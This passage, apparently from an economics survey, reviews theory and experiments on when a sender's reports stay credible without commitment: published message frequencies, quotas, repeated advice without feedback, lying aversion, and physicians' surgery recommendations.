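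A sender's reluctance to deceive can also make her messages credible, even if the receiver can check nothing. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, assume that a false message costs the sender more the further it moves the receiver's belief from where it should have been. Let the car seller's cost be c times that distance. Under honest labels, passing a bad car moves the buyer's belief from 0 to 1, so she gains 2 at a cost of c. Honest labels are therefore credible once c reaches 2, and they earn her 0.6 per car. The vaguer labels of her full-commitment rule would earn her 1.2, but they are credible only once c reaches 4, because a false pass moves the belief only from 0 to 0.5.

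The sender's rule also survives if the buyer can verify every result he sees but not whether she has hidden others. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by revealing any state that the belief allows. After a pass, the buyer already buys, so more evidence can't help her. After a fail, he knows that the car is bad, and no genuine evidence can change his mind. She therefore meets this condition, as the prosecutor does, and can earn 1.2 in some equilibrium. She would have trouble if the buyer did something even better for her once he was sure of the quality, such as buying a second car, because she could then gain by running extra tests and showing only the good results.

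Lin and Liu also compare their approach with Akbarpour and Li's 2020 work on credible auctions, in which an auctioneer can safely deviate from the rules if the outcome could also have occurred under honest conduct. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer could invent a bid just below the winner's. With cars, each buyer checks only whether his own experience fits the announced rule. The 1.2 rule fails because it sometimes passes bad cars, so no single buyer can object to getting one, and the seller can pass them all. Honest labels survive if buyers discover the quality after the sale, since a bad car with a pass would prove that the seller had lied. She would earn 0.6, which is still better than selling nothing.

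*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the assumption that the sender commits to a rule the receiver can see, but allows only rules under which no message, in any state, leaves the sender worse off than if she had disclosed nothing. The car seller's rule meets this condition. Selling a good car brings her 2 instead of 1, and a bad car that fails brings her nothing, as it would without labels. But the condition does little to reassure a buyer who can't monitor her, because she would still gain 2 by passing a car that should fail.

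The verdicts are reversed in their lending example. A credit agency knows which borrowers will repay, and half of them will. The lender makes a huge loan if repayment is certain, a small one if the probability of repayment is lower but at least 0.3, and otherwise none. The agency gets 10 from a huge loan, 1 from a small one and 0 from none. Honest reports bring it 5 on average, but they violate the condition, because a bad borrower would have got a small loan if the agency had said nothing. Yet the agency's payoff depends only on the loan, so a lender who can count the reports has no reason to doubt honest ones.

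## Can the message frequencies be enforced?

The prosecutor has no reason to move her 60 "guilty" labels between defendants, but she would gain by adding a 61st if the judge still believed her. Every result about published frequencies assumes that she sticks to the announced count. The judge can see when she departs from it, but this deters her only if he then does something she dislikes.

### A receiver who stops listening

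In Lin and Liu's one-shot game, the sender picks any reporting rule, and chance draws a state and a message according to it. The receiver sees the message and how often the rule produces each message, but not the rule itself. He can respond to the same message differently depending on whether those frequencies are what he expected.

Suppose the judge expects 60% of the labels to be "guilty". If he sees that share, he convicts the defendants with that label. If he sees any other share, even 61%, he decides that the labels mean nothing, returns to his prior of 0.3 and acquits everyone.

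The judge's reaction is rational if he believes the sender handed out labels at random, which can produce any set of shares. He should then act as he would without a report. If several actions are equally good for him at the prior, he can choose the one she likes least. She then gets her worst no-information payoff, whichever unexpected shares she picks.

Lin and Liu's Proposition 6 identifies the outcomes that this game can produce. They use subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy has to be optimal in the whole game and in every part of it that forms a complete game of its own. A rule and a receiver strategy arise in such an equilibrium (with no randomizing over strategies) if and only if

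- the rule is credible and the receiver responds optimally to it, and
- the sender gets at least her worst no-information payoff.

An equilibrium must meet these conditions because the sender could otherwise gain by deviating. She could switch to another rule with the same message shares. The receiver would respond as before, so the switch must not raise her payoff, which is the definition of credibility. She could also always send the same message. A receiver who sees one message with a share of 100% knows that it carries no information and has to act on his prior, so no threat can push the sender's payoff below what she gets in that case.

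Conversely, any stable outcome that gives the sender at least that much can be enforced if the receiver ignores her messages whenever their shares are unexpected. She gains nothing by reshuffling messages while keeping the shares fixed, because the rule is credible. She also gains nothing by changing the shares, because she would then get only her worst no-information payoff.

The second condition excludes some stable outcomes. If 60% of defendants were guilty instead of 30%, the judge would convict everyone without a report. Honest labelling would still be stable, because the prosecutor doesn't care which defendants the judge convicts, but it would give her 60 convictions per hundred defendants, while silence would give her 100. In the game, she would label everyone alike. The excluded outcomes don't matter for whether a sender can gain from persuasion.

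The game explains how a share of 60% can last, but not why the parties would settle on it. In the original example, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge expects a share of 30% and ignores the labels at any other share, which holds the prosecutor to honest labels. The judge's reaction to an unexpected share is also extreme. If the prosecutor labelled 59% of defendants "guilty" instead of 60%, he might reasonably suppose that she had kept to her rule and spared a few more innocent people, and he should then still convict. Lin and Liu note that using the stronger concept of perfect Bayesian equilibrium would not change their result, so it doesn't rule out such extreme reactions.

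A judge who ignores the prosecutor whenever her message frequencies are off runs into a problem when he counts actual reports. If she labels a hundred defendants honestly, she will label exactly 30 guilty less than one time in ten, so a judge who accepted only that count would usually ignore an honest prosecutor. If he allows a margin, she will use it. For example, if he accepts any count up to 70, she will label 70 defendants guilty, and on average at most 30 of them will be guilty, which is too few for him to convict.

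### Quotas on a finite batch

A more direct solution is to require the sender to use each message a fixed number of times. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed such quotas in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). In their model, agents face many copies of the same decision and must report their preferences with frequencies that match the known distribution. An agent who would like to claim an urgent need every time has to save the claim for the cases where it matters most. As the number of copies grows, quotas come close to achieving any decision rule that is efficient for the group, judged before anyone learns their own preferences.

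Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, report that later work extended the result to cyclically monotone decision rules. They show that no scheme for linking decisions can achieve any other rules in the limit, even with payments. Lin and Liu also credit the 2010 draft of Rahman's *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, which applied his link between detection and payment to quotas. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, argue that quota rules are optimal in a sender-receiver model.

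In most of this literature, whoever sets the quota also commits to a decision for each report, but Lin and Liu's receiver makes no commitment. In their finite model, the sender sees N items drawn independently from the prior and has to meet a quota for each message. The receiver knows the quotas and the prior but not how many items of each kind the batch contains. The sender's assignment of messages must be the best one for her in every possible batch, and the receiver's responses must be optimal for him on average across batches.

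Their Proposition 5 relates this model to the idealized one with an infinitely large population:

1. Suppose that arrangements that are credible and optimal for the receiver in finite batches come as close as we like to a given rule and strategy. Then the same rule and strategy are credible and optimal for the receiver in the idealized model.
2. Suppose that a rule is strictly credible in the idealized model and the receiver's strategy is strictly optimal. Then large enough finite batches have credible and receiver-optimal arrangements as close to them as we like.

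"Strictly" means that the rule is the sender's only best choice among those with the same message shares, and that the receiver's strategy is his only best response. This gives both of them room for error, which they need because no batch matches the prior perfectly. A small change in the batch alters the sender's best assignment only slightly if there is just one, but could lead her to choose a very different assignment if several are tied.

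The receiver needs a margin too. Suppose following the messages beats any other strategy by at least η in ordinary batches, and his payoffs span a range of d. He still does best to follow them if unusual batches have probability at most η ÷ (η + d), and they are that rare when batches are large enough.

The school's optimum narrowly fails this requirement because it leaves the employer exactly indifferent. With a quota of 60 passes in a hundred, the school passes every strong student it can and gives the remaining passes to weak ones. A class has 30 strong students on average, but very rarely it has more than 60, and some of them must then fail. The average number of strong students who pass is therefore very slightly below 30, and an employer who requires at least even odds hires nobody. With a quota of 59, the probability that a student who passes is strong is about 30/59, or 0.508. The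 employer now strictly prefers to hire, and the school's payoff drops only from 0.9 to 0.89.

The prosecutor doesn't care which defendants she labels, so she can't satisfy the strict version. She can still make a quota of 59 work by labelling the guilty ones first, so strictness is sufficient but not necessary.

### How many labels a quota makes wrong

A quota can force even an honest sender to mislabel items. Suppose that 30% of items are good on average and she must call exactly 30 in every hundred "good". If a batch of 100 contains 35 good items, she has to call five of them "bad". If it contains 26, she has to call four bad items "good". The number of good items per batch has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so she has to mislabel about 3.6 items on average.

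The middle column below gives this average for larger batches. The last column shows what happens if whoever set the quota thought only 29% of items were good.

| Items in the batch | Wrong labels with a 30% quota | Wrong labels with a 29% quota |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 366 | 10,000 |

With the right quota, a batch a hundred times larger has only ten times as many wrong labels, so two such increases cut their share from 3.6% to 0.37% and then to 0.037%. If the quota is off by one percentage point, the share never falls below 1%. That error hardly matters in a batch of a hundred, but it outweighs chance variation once a batch has more than about 1,300 items.

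Ball and Kattwinkel prove a general bound for a single agent who reports on many problems. If the intended decision rule is cyclically monotone, the agent has an optimal way of reporting under which the share of wrong decisions is at most

(number of types − 1) × (distance between the quota and the actual frequencies)

The distance is the smallest share of items whose type would have to change for the frequencies to match the quota. With two types that call for different decisions, the share of errors equals the distance, as in the table. With more types, one surplus item can set off what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies".

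Suppose a quota allows 10 reports each of "low", "medium" and "high", but the batch has 9 low items, 10 medium and 11 high. The agent could meet the quota with a single error by calling one high item "low". If her loss from each error is the squared distance between the report and the truth, she would lose 2² = 4. She would rather call one high item "medium" and one medium item "low", for a total loss of 1 + 1 = 2. The share of wrong reports is then 2/30, which equals the bound of 2 × 1/30.

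In Ball and Kattwinkel's prescription example, a suitable quota for a doctor with 100 patients guarantees that at most five of them, on average, get the wrong medication. If a doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates their need by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong medication.

A cleverer scheme wouldn't remove the second kind of error. Provably, no way of linking decisions can achieve the same nontrivial rule for every population in a range, however large the batch. Quotas give the best possible guarantee against a wrong estimate. So someone who doesn't know the base rate well should expect errors that more data from the same sender will not fix.

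A few wrong labels matter less to Lin and Liu's receiver. He responds to what a label means on average, so they change his action only if he was almost indifferent. The prosecutor and the school would both like to leave him almost indifferent, so each has to accept slightly less than her optimum to ensure that he still takes the action she wants when a few labels are wrong.

### Counting reports as they arrive

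Someone has to impose a quota, and Jain shows how the receiver can do so himself if he deals with the same sender many times. In each period, the sender observes a new state and sends a message, and the receiver acts. The sender never learns what the receiver did or what she earned, like a financial adviser who doesn't find out whether the client followed her advice. The receiver never learns the state, so he can check only her record of messages.

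The judge divides time into blocks and keeps a counter for each message. Suppose each block contains 100 cases, with 60 places for "guilty" and 40 for "innocent". He follows a label as long as it has places left. If the "guilty" places run out first, he acquits everyone else in the block, whatever the prosecutor says. If the "innocent" places run out first, he convicts everyone else. The counters reset to zero at the end of each block.

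A prosecutor who labels everyone "guilty" gets convictions in the first 60 cases of each block and none in the last 40. Any other strategy also gets her 60 convictions. More generally, the receiver takes the action tied to each message a fixed number of times per block, whatever the sender says, so the sender can change only which states lead to which action. Every deviation is therefore equivalent to reshuffling messages across states while keeping their shares fixed, which doesn't benefit the sender if the rule is credible.

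A sender who follows the rule seldom reaches the limits set by the counters. The judge has to override, on average, about four of the prosecutor's labels in a block of 100 cases and about 39 in a block of 10,000.

Jain's Theorem 1 states that every equilibrium payoff of the frequency model is also a uniform equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. This means that for any margin of error ε, the parties have strategies that come within ε of the payoff, and neither party can gain more than ε by deviating. The same strategies work for all sufficiently patient players. The parties can also reach any average of such payoffs by using different quotas in different parts of a block.

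The theorem allows today's state to depend on yesterday's, provided that the chance of moving to any given state is the same from every other state. Independent states satisfy this, and so does any process with just two states. The condition ensures that the sender can produce the same beliefs in every period, even though the receiver remembers her earlier messages.

In Jain's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker gets 4 from the good reform, 0 from the bad one and 3 from the status quo, so he adopts a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 if he adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1 and 0 if he keeps the status quo.

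Suppose it has to recommend each reform half the time. It can then tell the truth, and it gets

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 3/2

It does better if the quotas are one third for reform 1 and two thirds for reform 2. It recommends reform 1 only when that reform is good, which leaves a probability of exactly 3/4 that reform 2 is good when it recommends reform 2. The lawmaker follows both recommendations, and the think tank gets

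⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 5/3

This is also the best the think tank could do with full commitment. In a single round of cheap talk, it can get at most 1, because both recommendations must give it the same payoff. The lawmaker can make the payoffs equal by adopting reform 2 only half the time when the think tank recommends it.

### What a longer record can reveal

Jain proves that when states are independent across periods, the uniform equilibrium payoffs are exactly the payoffs of the frequency model and their averages. If the sender secretly reassigns messages while keeping their shares, the sequence of messages still looks like a series of independent draws with the same probabilities, so no statistical test on her record can expose her.

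Correlated states give the receiver more to work with. In another of Jain's examples, the state stays the same from one period to the next with probability 2/3, and the payoffs are:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₀ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sender, state 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Receiver, state 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | −8 |
| Receiver, state 2 | −8 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

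The columns are ordered from the action he prefers when confident of state 1 to the one he prefers when confident of state 2. He takes a₁ if the probability of state 2 is below 1/4 and a₄ if it is above 3/4.

In the frequency model with two messages, no message can bring the receiver's probability of state 2 below 1/4. A message that did would lead to a₁, which is worth 1 more to the sender in state 2 than in state 1. The other message would leave a belief above 1/2 and lead to a₀, a₃ or a₄, each of which is worth the same to her in both states. She would then gain by moving some state-2 cases to the first message and equally many state-1 cases to the second, which keeps the message frequencies unchanged. At any belief p of at least 1/4, the receiver's best action gives him at most 4p, and since p averages 1/2, his payoff is at most 2.

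In the repeated game, the receiver can get an average payoff of 7/3. The sender reveals the state in every odd period and repeats the same message in the next period. If the two messages ever differ, the receiver takes a₀ from then on. In odd periods, the receiver knows the state and gets 4. In even periods, he believes the state is unchanged with probability 2/3, takes a₂ or a₃, and gets 2/3.

Swapping the messages in odd periods would still raise the sender's payoff in those periods by 1/2, but she would have to repeat the false message in the next period, which would lower her payoff there by 5/6. One report now influences two decisions because the state tends to persist. (The receiver could get the same result by ignoring the repeated message and acting on his memory of the first one.) If the states were independent, he could learn nothing about today's state from yesterday's report.

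The sender can still lie undetected by inventing a sequence of states with the same statistical pattern as the true one and reporting it as real. Jérôme Renault, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille analysed this kind of deception in *Dynamic Sender–Receiver Games* (2013), where the sender reports states directly and sees the receiver's actions. For processes of the kind Jain studies, they found that an outcome can be sustained in equilibrium only if the sender can't gain from such a deception, and this is the only restriction on the sender's side. Jain proves that this condition is still necessary when the sender sees no actions, but does not prove that it is sufficient. It is not yet fully known what correlated records can achieve.

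### Why a stricter equilibrium concept reverses the answer

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study nearly the same relationship and reach the opposite conclusion. Their expert also gets no feedback, and the states are independent. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps but can never restore commitment without feedback. By Jain's account, repetition doesn't help the sender at all if her payoff is state-independent. The think tank would then get 1 instead of 5/3, and the prosecutor zero instead of 60%.

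The disagreement arises because the models place different requirements on the receiver. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires him to take his best action after every history. Suppose the prosecutor has already used all 40 "innocent" labels and then labels one more defendant "innocent". In Jain's construction, the judge must convict this defendant despite believing him to be innocent. The prosecutor will never see the verdict, so convicting lowers the judge's payoff by 1 without affecting her future reports. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, he would therefore acquit.

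Such a judge can't give the prosecutor any reason to hold back. Let V be the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can get in any equilibrium of this stricter kind, and take an equilibrium that achieves it. In the first case, the judge's belief averages 0.3 across the labels the prosecutor uses, so at least one of them leads to an acquittal. The prosecutor doesn't care who is guilty, so every label she uses must be worth V to her once she counts later cases. The label that leads to an acquittal brings her nothing now and at most V per case afterwards. If she values the present at all, that label can be worth V only if V is zero.

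This argument doesn't apply to Jain's judge, because he makes up for a lost case by convicting at a higher rate in the rest of the block. If the first label in a block of 100 is "innocent", the prosecutor loses that case, but 60 of the remaining 99 will still end in conviction, a rate of 60.6%. The judge can keep this promise because he sometimes convicts people he believes are innocent. A judge who always acts on his beliefs couldn't keep it, since he can't convict more than 60% on average.

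He does so rarely, about twice per block of 100 cases, for an average loss of 0.02 per case. In blocks of 10,000, the loss is 0.002 per case. The acquittals that the other counter forces on him don't add to this loss, because he is indifferent between verdicts after "guilty". A uniform equilibrium allows losses that disappear as blocks grow longer, but a perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows none. So whether the prosecutor wins 60% of her cases or none depends on whether the judge will accept a loss of two wrong verdicts per thousand cases.

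Which answer applies depends on whether the receiver can commit to a policy. An organisation might well follow a quota even when there is reason not to in an individual case. A judge who decides each case on its merits would not, so the result of Kuvalekar and colleagues seems the better guide for him. Even with repetition, Jain's model still requires a little commitment, but from the receiver instead of the sender.

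Results in other models of repeated advice also depend on how the parties are assumed to behave. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) find that a decision-maker can get his best payoff in some subgame perfect equilibrium, but that no outcome close to it survives if the parties can renegotiate. The outcome that survives is typically a compromise between them. This casts some doubt on threats to stop listening, because a receiver who benefits from the reports would want to resume communication after a breach. Feedback about past states helps, but not always enough. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (2016), James Best and Daniel Quigley study a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers, with a noisy signal of the truth after each period. She can reach her full-commitment optimum only if the optimal rule is what they call "honest".

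### Reports that arrive together

In both models of repeated advice without feedback, the receivers must act on each message before the next one arrives. If the reports come in a single batch, the quota no longer conflicts with the judge's beliefs.

Suppose the prosecutor knows the facts of all 100 cases and submits all her labels at once. The judge believes the labels if exactly 59 of them are "guilty", and otherwise treats them as meaningless. She labels 59 defendants "guilty", starting with those who are. On average almost exactly 30 of the 59 are guilty, so he convicts them all. If he saw 60 "guilty" labels, he would believe that she had assigned them at random and would acquit everyone. He always takes his best action given his beliefs, and she has no reason to change the count. She wins 59 convictions per 100 cases, but would win none under the same strict concept if he had to decide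 each case as it arrived.

This arrangement combines the threat in Lin and Liu's one-shot game with their finite batch, and it needs neither an outside quota nor a judge who acts against his beliefs. Lin and Liu mention a related idea from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh's *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007), in which a sender ranks several issues and so can't put all of them first.

The judge is as quick as before to suspect a 60th label, and he still depends on an indifferent prosecutor to label the guilty first. The school is in a better position because it prefers to pass its strong students. It also tends to release a whole class's grades together, so employers can check the totals before they hire anyone. A rating agency that issues its ratings one at a time can't rely on this check unless investors wait for the totals before they act.

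## Would senders use the deviations open to them?

The model treats a sender who would gain a little from a reshuffle the same as one who would gain a lot. Real senders may pass up small gains, because a reshuffle takes effort and some people dislike making false reports even when nobody can catch them. This matters because published frequencies can work perfectly in one setting and fail completely in an almost identical one.

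### A small change in what the seller wants

In the used-car example, an unsold good car is worth 1 to the seller. The calculation below replaces that 1 with a number r and leaves the rest of Lin and Liu's model unchanged.

At r = 0, the seller cares only about how many cars she sells, just as the prosecutor cares only about how many convictions she wins. The seller's full-commitment rule, which passes 30 good cars and 30 bad ones in every hundred, is credible and earns her 1.2 per car. At any r above 0, she gains r each time she passes a bad car in place of a good one. The buyer anticipates this and buys nothing, so the seller gets only 0.3r per car, from the good cars she keeps.

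| Value of an unsold good car (r) | Payoff with full commitment | Best stable payoff | Gain from the full swap | Cost per relabelled car that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | none needed |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The full-commitment payoff stays at 1.2 because that rule sells every good car, so the value of keeping one doesn't affect it. If r were slightly negative, perhaps because good cars cost more to insure while they wait for a buyer, each swap would lose the seller money and she would have a strict reason to follow the rule. Without full commitment, her payoff falls from 1.2 to almost nothing as r rises past zero.

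The last column shows why this drop may not matter much in practice. The full swap relabels 60 cars in every hundred, 30 good and 30 bad, and brings the seller 30r. Any cost above r/2 per relabelled car therefore makes every swap unprofitable and restores the 1.2. At r = 0.01, this threshold is 0.005, or 1/400 of what she gets from selling a car. Almost any friction would exceed it, such as having to falsify an inspection sheet or persuade a mechanic to keep quiet. At r = 1, the threshold is a quarter of what she gets from a sale, and it is much harder to assume that the cost would exceed that.

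If the buyer trusts the labels and the seller carries out the full swap, he loses 0.6 per car on the lot, however small r is. To decide whether to trust her, he has to compare her gain from a swap with her cost of making one, and he can't see either.

A sender might also choose labels that are hard to fake. Eilat and Neeman describe a model by Nguyen and Tan in which the sender can privately change a test's result at a cost that depends on the result. She does better if the messages that lead to the beliefs she most wants receivers to hold are the hardest to imitate. A car dealer, for example, could print passes, but not fails, on numbered certificates.

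### What an indifferent sender will do

At r = 0, the seller does equally well under every rule that passes the same number of cars, so she has no reason either to cheat or to keep her promise. Her promised rule is credible only because of this tie.

The prosecutor is in the same position. If she has to read a file to find out who is guilty, and reading takes any effort, she would do better to draw 60 names at random. A judge who expected this would acquit everyone. Lin and Liu's sender knows the state without effort, so this problem doesn't arise in their model.

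The school that prefers to place strong students is in a safer position. If it passed 60 students at random, it would get 78 per hundred students instead of 90, so finding out who is strong is worth up to 12 to it.

A slight dislike of false labels would help the prosecutor. Her promised rule calls 30 innocent people "guilty", which is the fewest false statements she can make with 60 "guilty" labels to hand out. Each time she gives a "guilty" label to an innocent defendant instead of a guilty one, she makes two more. So she will label the guilty first if she minds false labels more than she minds the reading.

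*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave when a lie leaves their own pay unchanged. In each round, two workers reported whether they were beginners or experts, and a fixed scheme set their tasks and salaries. A beginner earned the same whichever he reported. Claiming to be an expert normally raised his colleague's pay by 2 and always lowered the pay of a third person, the "staffer", by 2. Each of the 159 subjects played one of several versions. Some versions required them to type a full sentence, such as "I am a beginner", and others a neutral label, such as "Option A", with identical consequences.

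Brown and colleagues found that the explicit wording made play more truthful and raised the staffer's pay. They also added a third option, declining to answer, which meant that lying cost a beginner money whenever his colleague declined. Adding this option had a smaller effect than the wording.

The names of the messages make no difference in Lin and Liu's model, but they might affect what an indifferent sender does. A prosecutor who must sign a statement that a defendant is guilty seems more likely to keep to her rule than an agency that assigns cases to "tier 1" and "tier 2". However, the experiment did not fix how often each message was sent, and its subjects could see whom their lies would hurt.

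### Senders who can go back on a plan

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, gave senders a profitable way to break their word. Their subjects, 384 New York University students, played a game much like the prosecutor's. A computer drew a ball from an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

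The sender first announced a plan that set how often she would send each message for each colour of ball. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The computer used the announced plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise used the revision. At 100%, she was fully committed to the announced plan and could not revise it. In half the treatments she could send any message, and in the rest she could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

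Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the senders' messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess an ideal Bayesian receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages would never help that receiver, and 1 means they always reveal the colour. The researchers used the last ten of 25 rounds, after subjects had had time to learn.

| | Plan binds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
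|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can say anything: theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can say anything: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Sender can't name the wrong colour: theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can't name the wrong colour: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

When senders could say anything and the plan was 80% binding, their announced plans scored 0.43 on average, but their revisions scored 0.02. Most of the change came from blue balls, which senders reported as blue less often in their revisions than they had promised.

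Senders revised their plans much as the theory predicts, and most of the departures from the theory were in the plans they first announced. Fréchette and colleagues attribute some of these departures to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders planned as if they could not bind themselves and so missed the benefit of doing so.

Some honesty remained even when the plan was only 20% binding and senders could say anything. An ideal receiver would on average have put the chance of red at 41% when the ball was red and 30% when it was blue, whereas theory predicts no difference. The score of 0.00 does not reflect this difference because the messages were seldom informative enough to change the receiver's guess.

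Receivers also took account of whether the sender could revise. When the plan was fully binding, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the announced plan implied that a "red" message was more likely true than false than if it did not. When the plan was 20% binding, the difference was only 6 points. This fits the assumption that receivers discount promises the sender has reason to break.

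These senders, however, could change the message shares freely, and the profitable revision was to say "red" more often. If the number of "red" messages had been fixed, they would have gained nothing by changing which balls they called "red", because their pay did not depend on the ball's colour. A used-car seller's swap is also more complicated, since she has to take a pass away from one car to give it to another. The experiment makes it likely that people will take a simple, profitable deviation, but it does not show whether they would find the seller's swap.

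Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Fréchette and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues on a market with adverse selection, where theory predicted no trade with or without communication. Communication increased trade, partly because receivers were too credulous. If used-car buyers made the same mistake, cars would sell, the seller would collect up to 1.5 per car and the buyers would bear the loss. Lin and Liu's result rules out profitable deception only because it assumes that the buyer anticipates it.

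### Quotas in the laboratory

Engelmann and Grimm (2008), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, did fix the number of messages. Two players disagreed about which version of a project to choose. Each was equally likely to have a strong preference, which paid him 60 pence if he got his way, or a weak one, which paid him 30. Both stated how strong their preference was. The stronger statement won, and a coin flip settled ties. The experimenters knew the true preferences, so they could compare each statement with the truth.

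When the computer matched players at random each round, they overwhelmingly claimed strong preferences, whatever their real preferences were. Other subjects could claim a strong preference at most 20 times in 40 rounds, a version of the quota that Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed. Under that limit, subjects achieved nearly all the possible gains in efficiency.

Because of the payoffs, this result supports only the optimistic half of Lin and Liu's theory. If the opponent reports honestly, claiming a strong preference raises a player's chance of winning from 1/4 to 3/4. That increase is worth 30 pence to him when his preference is strong and 15 when it is weak, so moving a "strong" claim from a strong case to a weak one costs him 15 pence on average. He is in the same position as the school, which loses 1 each time it passes a weak student in place of a strong one. The experiment shows that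 people given a quota will sort their cases truthfully when truthful sorting pays, but it can't show what they would do when it doesn't.

It also had no receiver who might stop believing the messages, because a fixed rule turned them into decisions. Engelmann and Grimm also studied whether players could create a quota themselves. In those treatments, a player could not tell whether any single claim was honest and could judge his partner only by how often she claimed a strong preference, which is all that Lin and Liu's receiver sees. Honesty and efficiency did not increase significantly when the same pairs stayed together for the whole experiment, or when players interacted repeatedly in groups of four with randomly assigned partners. Both increased significantly only when players could choose their partners.

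Engelmann and Grimm's extra treatments suggest that players had more trouble reaching an unspoken agreement on how many strong claims were acceptable than dealing with the claims' ambiguity. Lin and Liu's one-shot game leaves the same question open.

Engelmann and Grimm also mention an experiment by Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, in which players divided votes among several issues. Players generally voted as the theory predicts when there were two issues and departed from it more often when there were more, although efficiency stayed close to the predicted level. Senders might similarly notice a two-way swap but overlook a rotation like the recruiter's, which benefits her only if she moves all three groups at once. If so, senders could in practice still follow some rules that fail cyclical monotonicity.

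No published experiment appears to have let senders profit by reassigning messages while the share of each message stayed fixed. Such an experiment would be easy to run. A sender might see 30 balls, 10 red and 20 blue, and have to label exactly 18 of them "red". As before, she would earn $2 for each guess of red, but she would also earn 10 cents for each red ball the receiver guessed was blue.

| Sender's labelling, if the receiver trusts it | Red balls among the 18 labelled "red" | Sender's earnings | Receiver's correct guesses |
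|---|---|---|---|
| All the red balls labelled "red" | 10 | $36 | 22 of 30 |
| All the red balls labelled "blue" | 0 | $37 | 2 of 30 |

A receiver who ignored the labels and always guessed blue would be right 20 times. Under Lin and Liu's theory, he should do so if the bonus is 10 cents, but he can safely follow the labels if there is a 10-cent penalty instead. With no bonus, the honest labelling is credible but the sender is indifferent. Varying the bonus would show how large the gain must be before people start to swap.

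### How much people dislike lying

Subjects in simpler experiments give up a lot of money to avoid lying. In a standard design, each subject rolls a die in private and reports the result, which determines his pay. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The result held when the stakes were 500 times higher and when subjects repeated the task up to 50 times.

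A preference this strong could protect many rules that are not credible under the theory. In Eilat and Neeman's model, where a seller who deceives the buyer loses utility equal to c times the shift in the buyer's belief, the car seller's full-commitment rule needed a c of at least 4. When the published count fixes the number of passes, each swap moves the buyer's belief from 0.5 to 0 for the good car and from 0 to 0.5 for the bad one. The seller loses c in total and gains r, so c has to reach only r. In the original example, where r is 1, the published count lowers the required c from 4 to 1.

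But the die-rolling studies can't show how people feel about such swaps. The experimenters don't see the rolls. They know only how often each number should come up and how often subjects report it, so they detect lies from the difference between the two. If one subject rolled a six and reported a two while another did the reverse, the totals would be unchanged and neither lie would be detected. These studies therefore detect only the lies that a published count would also expose.

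The willingness to lie also depends on the setting. The senders in the urn game could have told the truth, but they revised their plans to remove nearly all the useful information. They were playing repeatedly against people who knew their incentives, and may have regarded a false message as a move in the game. A dealer negotiating with wary buyers seems more like these senders than like someone reporting a die roll to a researcher. An organisation can also divide the work so that nobody who gains from a false label has to write it, for example by having one person set the targets and another sign the report.

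### Physicians and their patients

The field study Lin and Liu discuss is Xiang's *Physicians as Persuaders* (2019). It uses health insurance claims from a Chinese city to study treatment for neck arthritis, where the choice between surgery and drugs is usually discretionary. Physicians earn a share of hospital revenue and so make more from surgery. They know how much a patient would benefit from it, but the patient has to rely on their advice.

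Xiang models this as Bayesian persuasion. The physician commits to a cutoff and recommends surgery to every patient whose benefit exceeds it. She can set the cutoff lower than a well-informed patient would, but not so low that patients would be better off refusing her recommendation. Xiang estimates that 8% of patients choose surgery and that almost half of them would have chosen drugs if they had known what the physician knew. After a reform widened the gap between the charges for surgery and for other treatment, surgery became nearly three times as common, with no clear change in readmissions within 30 days.

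Xiang assumes commitment and does not test it. Lin and Liu argue that the assumption may be harmless in this setting. The patient has two options, and both he and the physician gain more from surgery when it would help him more, so the full-commitment optimum is stable if patients know how often physicians recommend surgery. Xiang accepts the argument and adds that patients may well know the rate, since some hospitals publish statistics on the treatments they recommend for similar conditions. The statistics would have to be quite specific, because a physician's cutoff in the model depends on the patient's insurance and what he has to pay.

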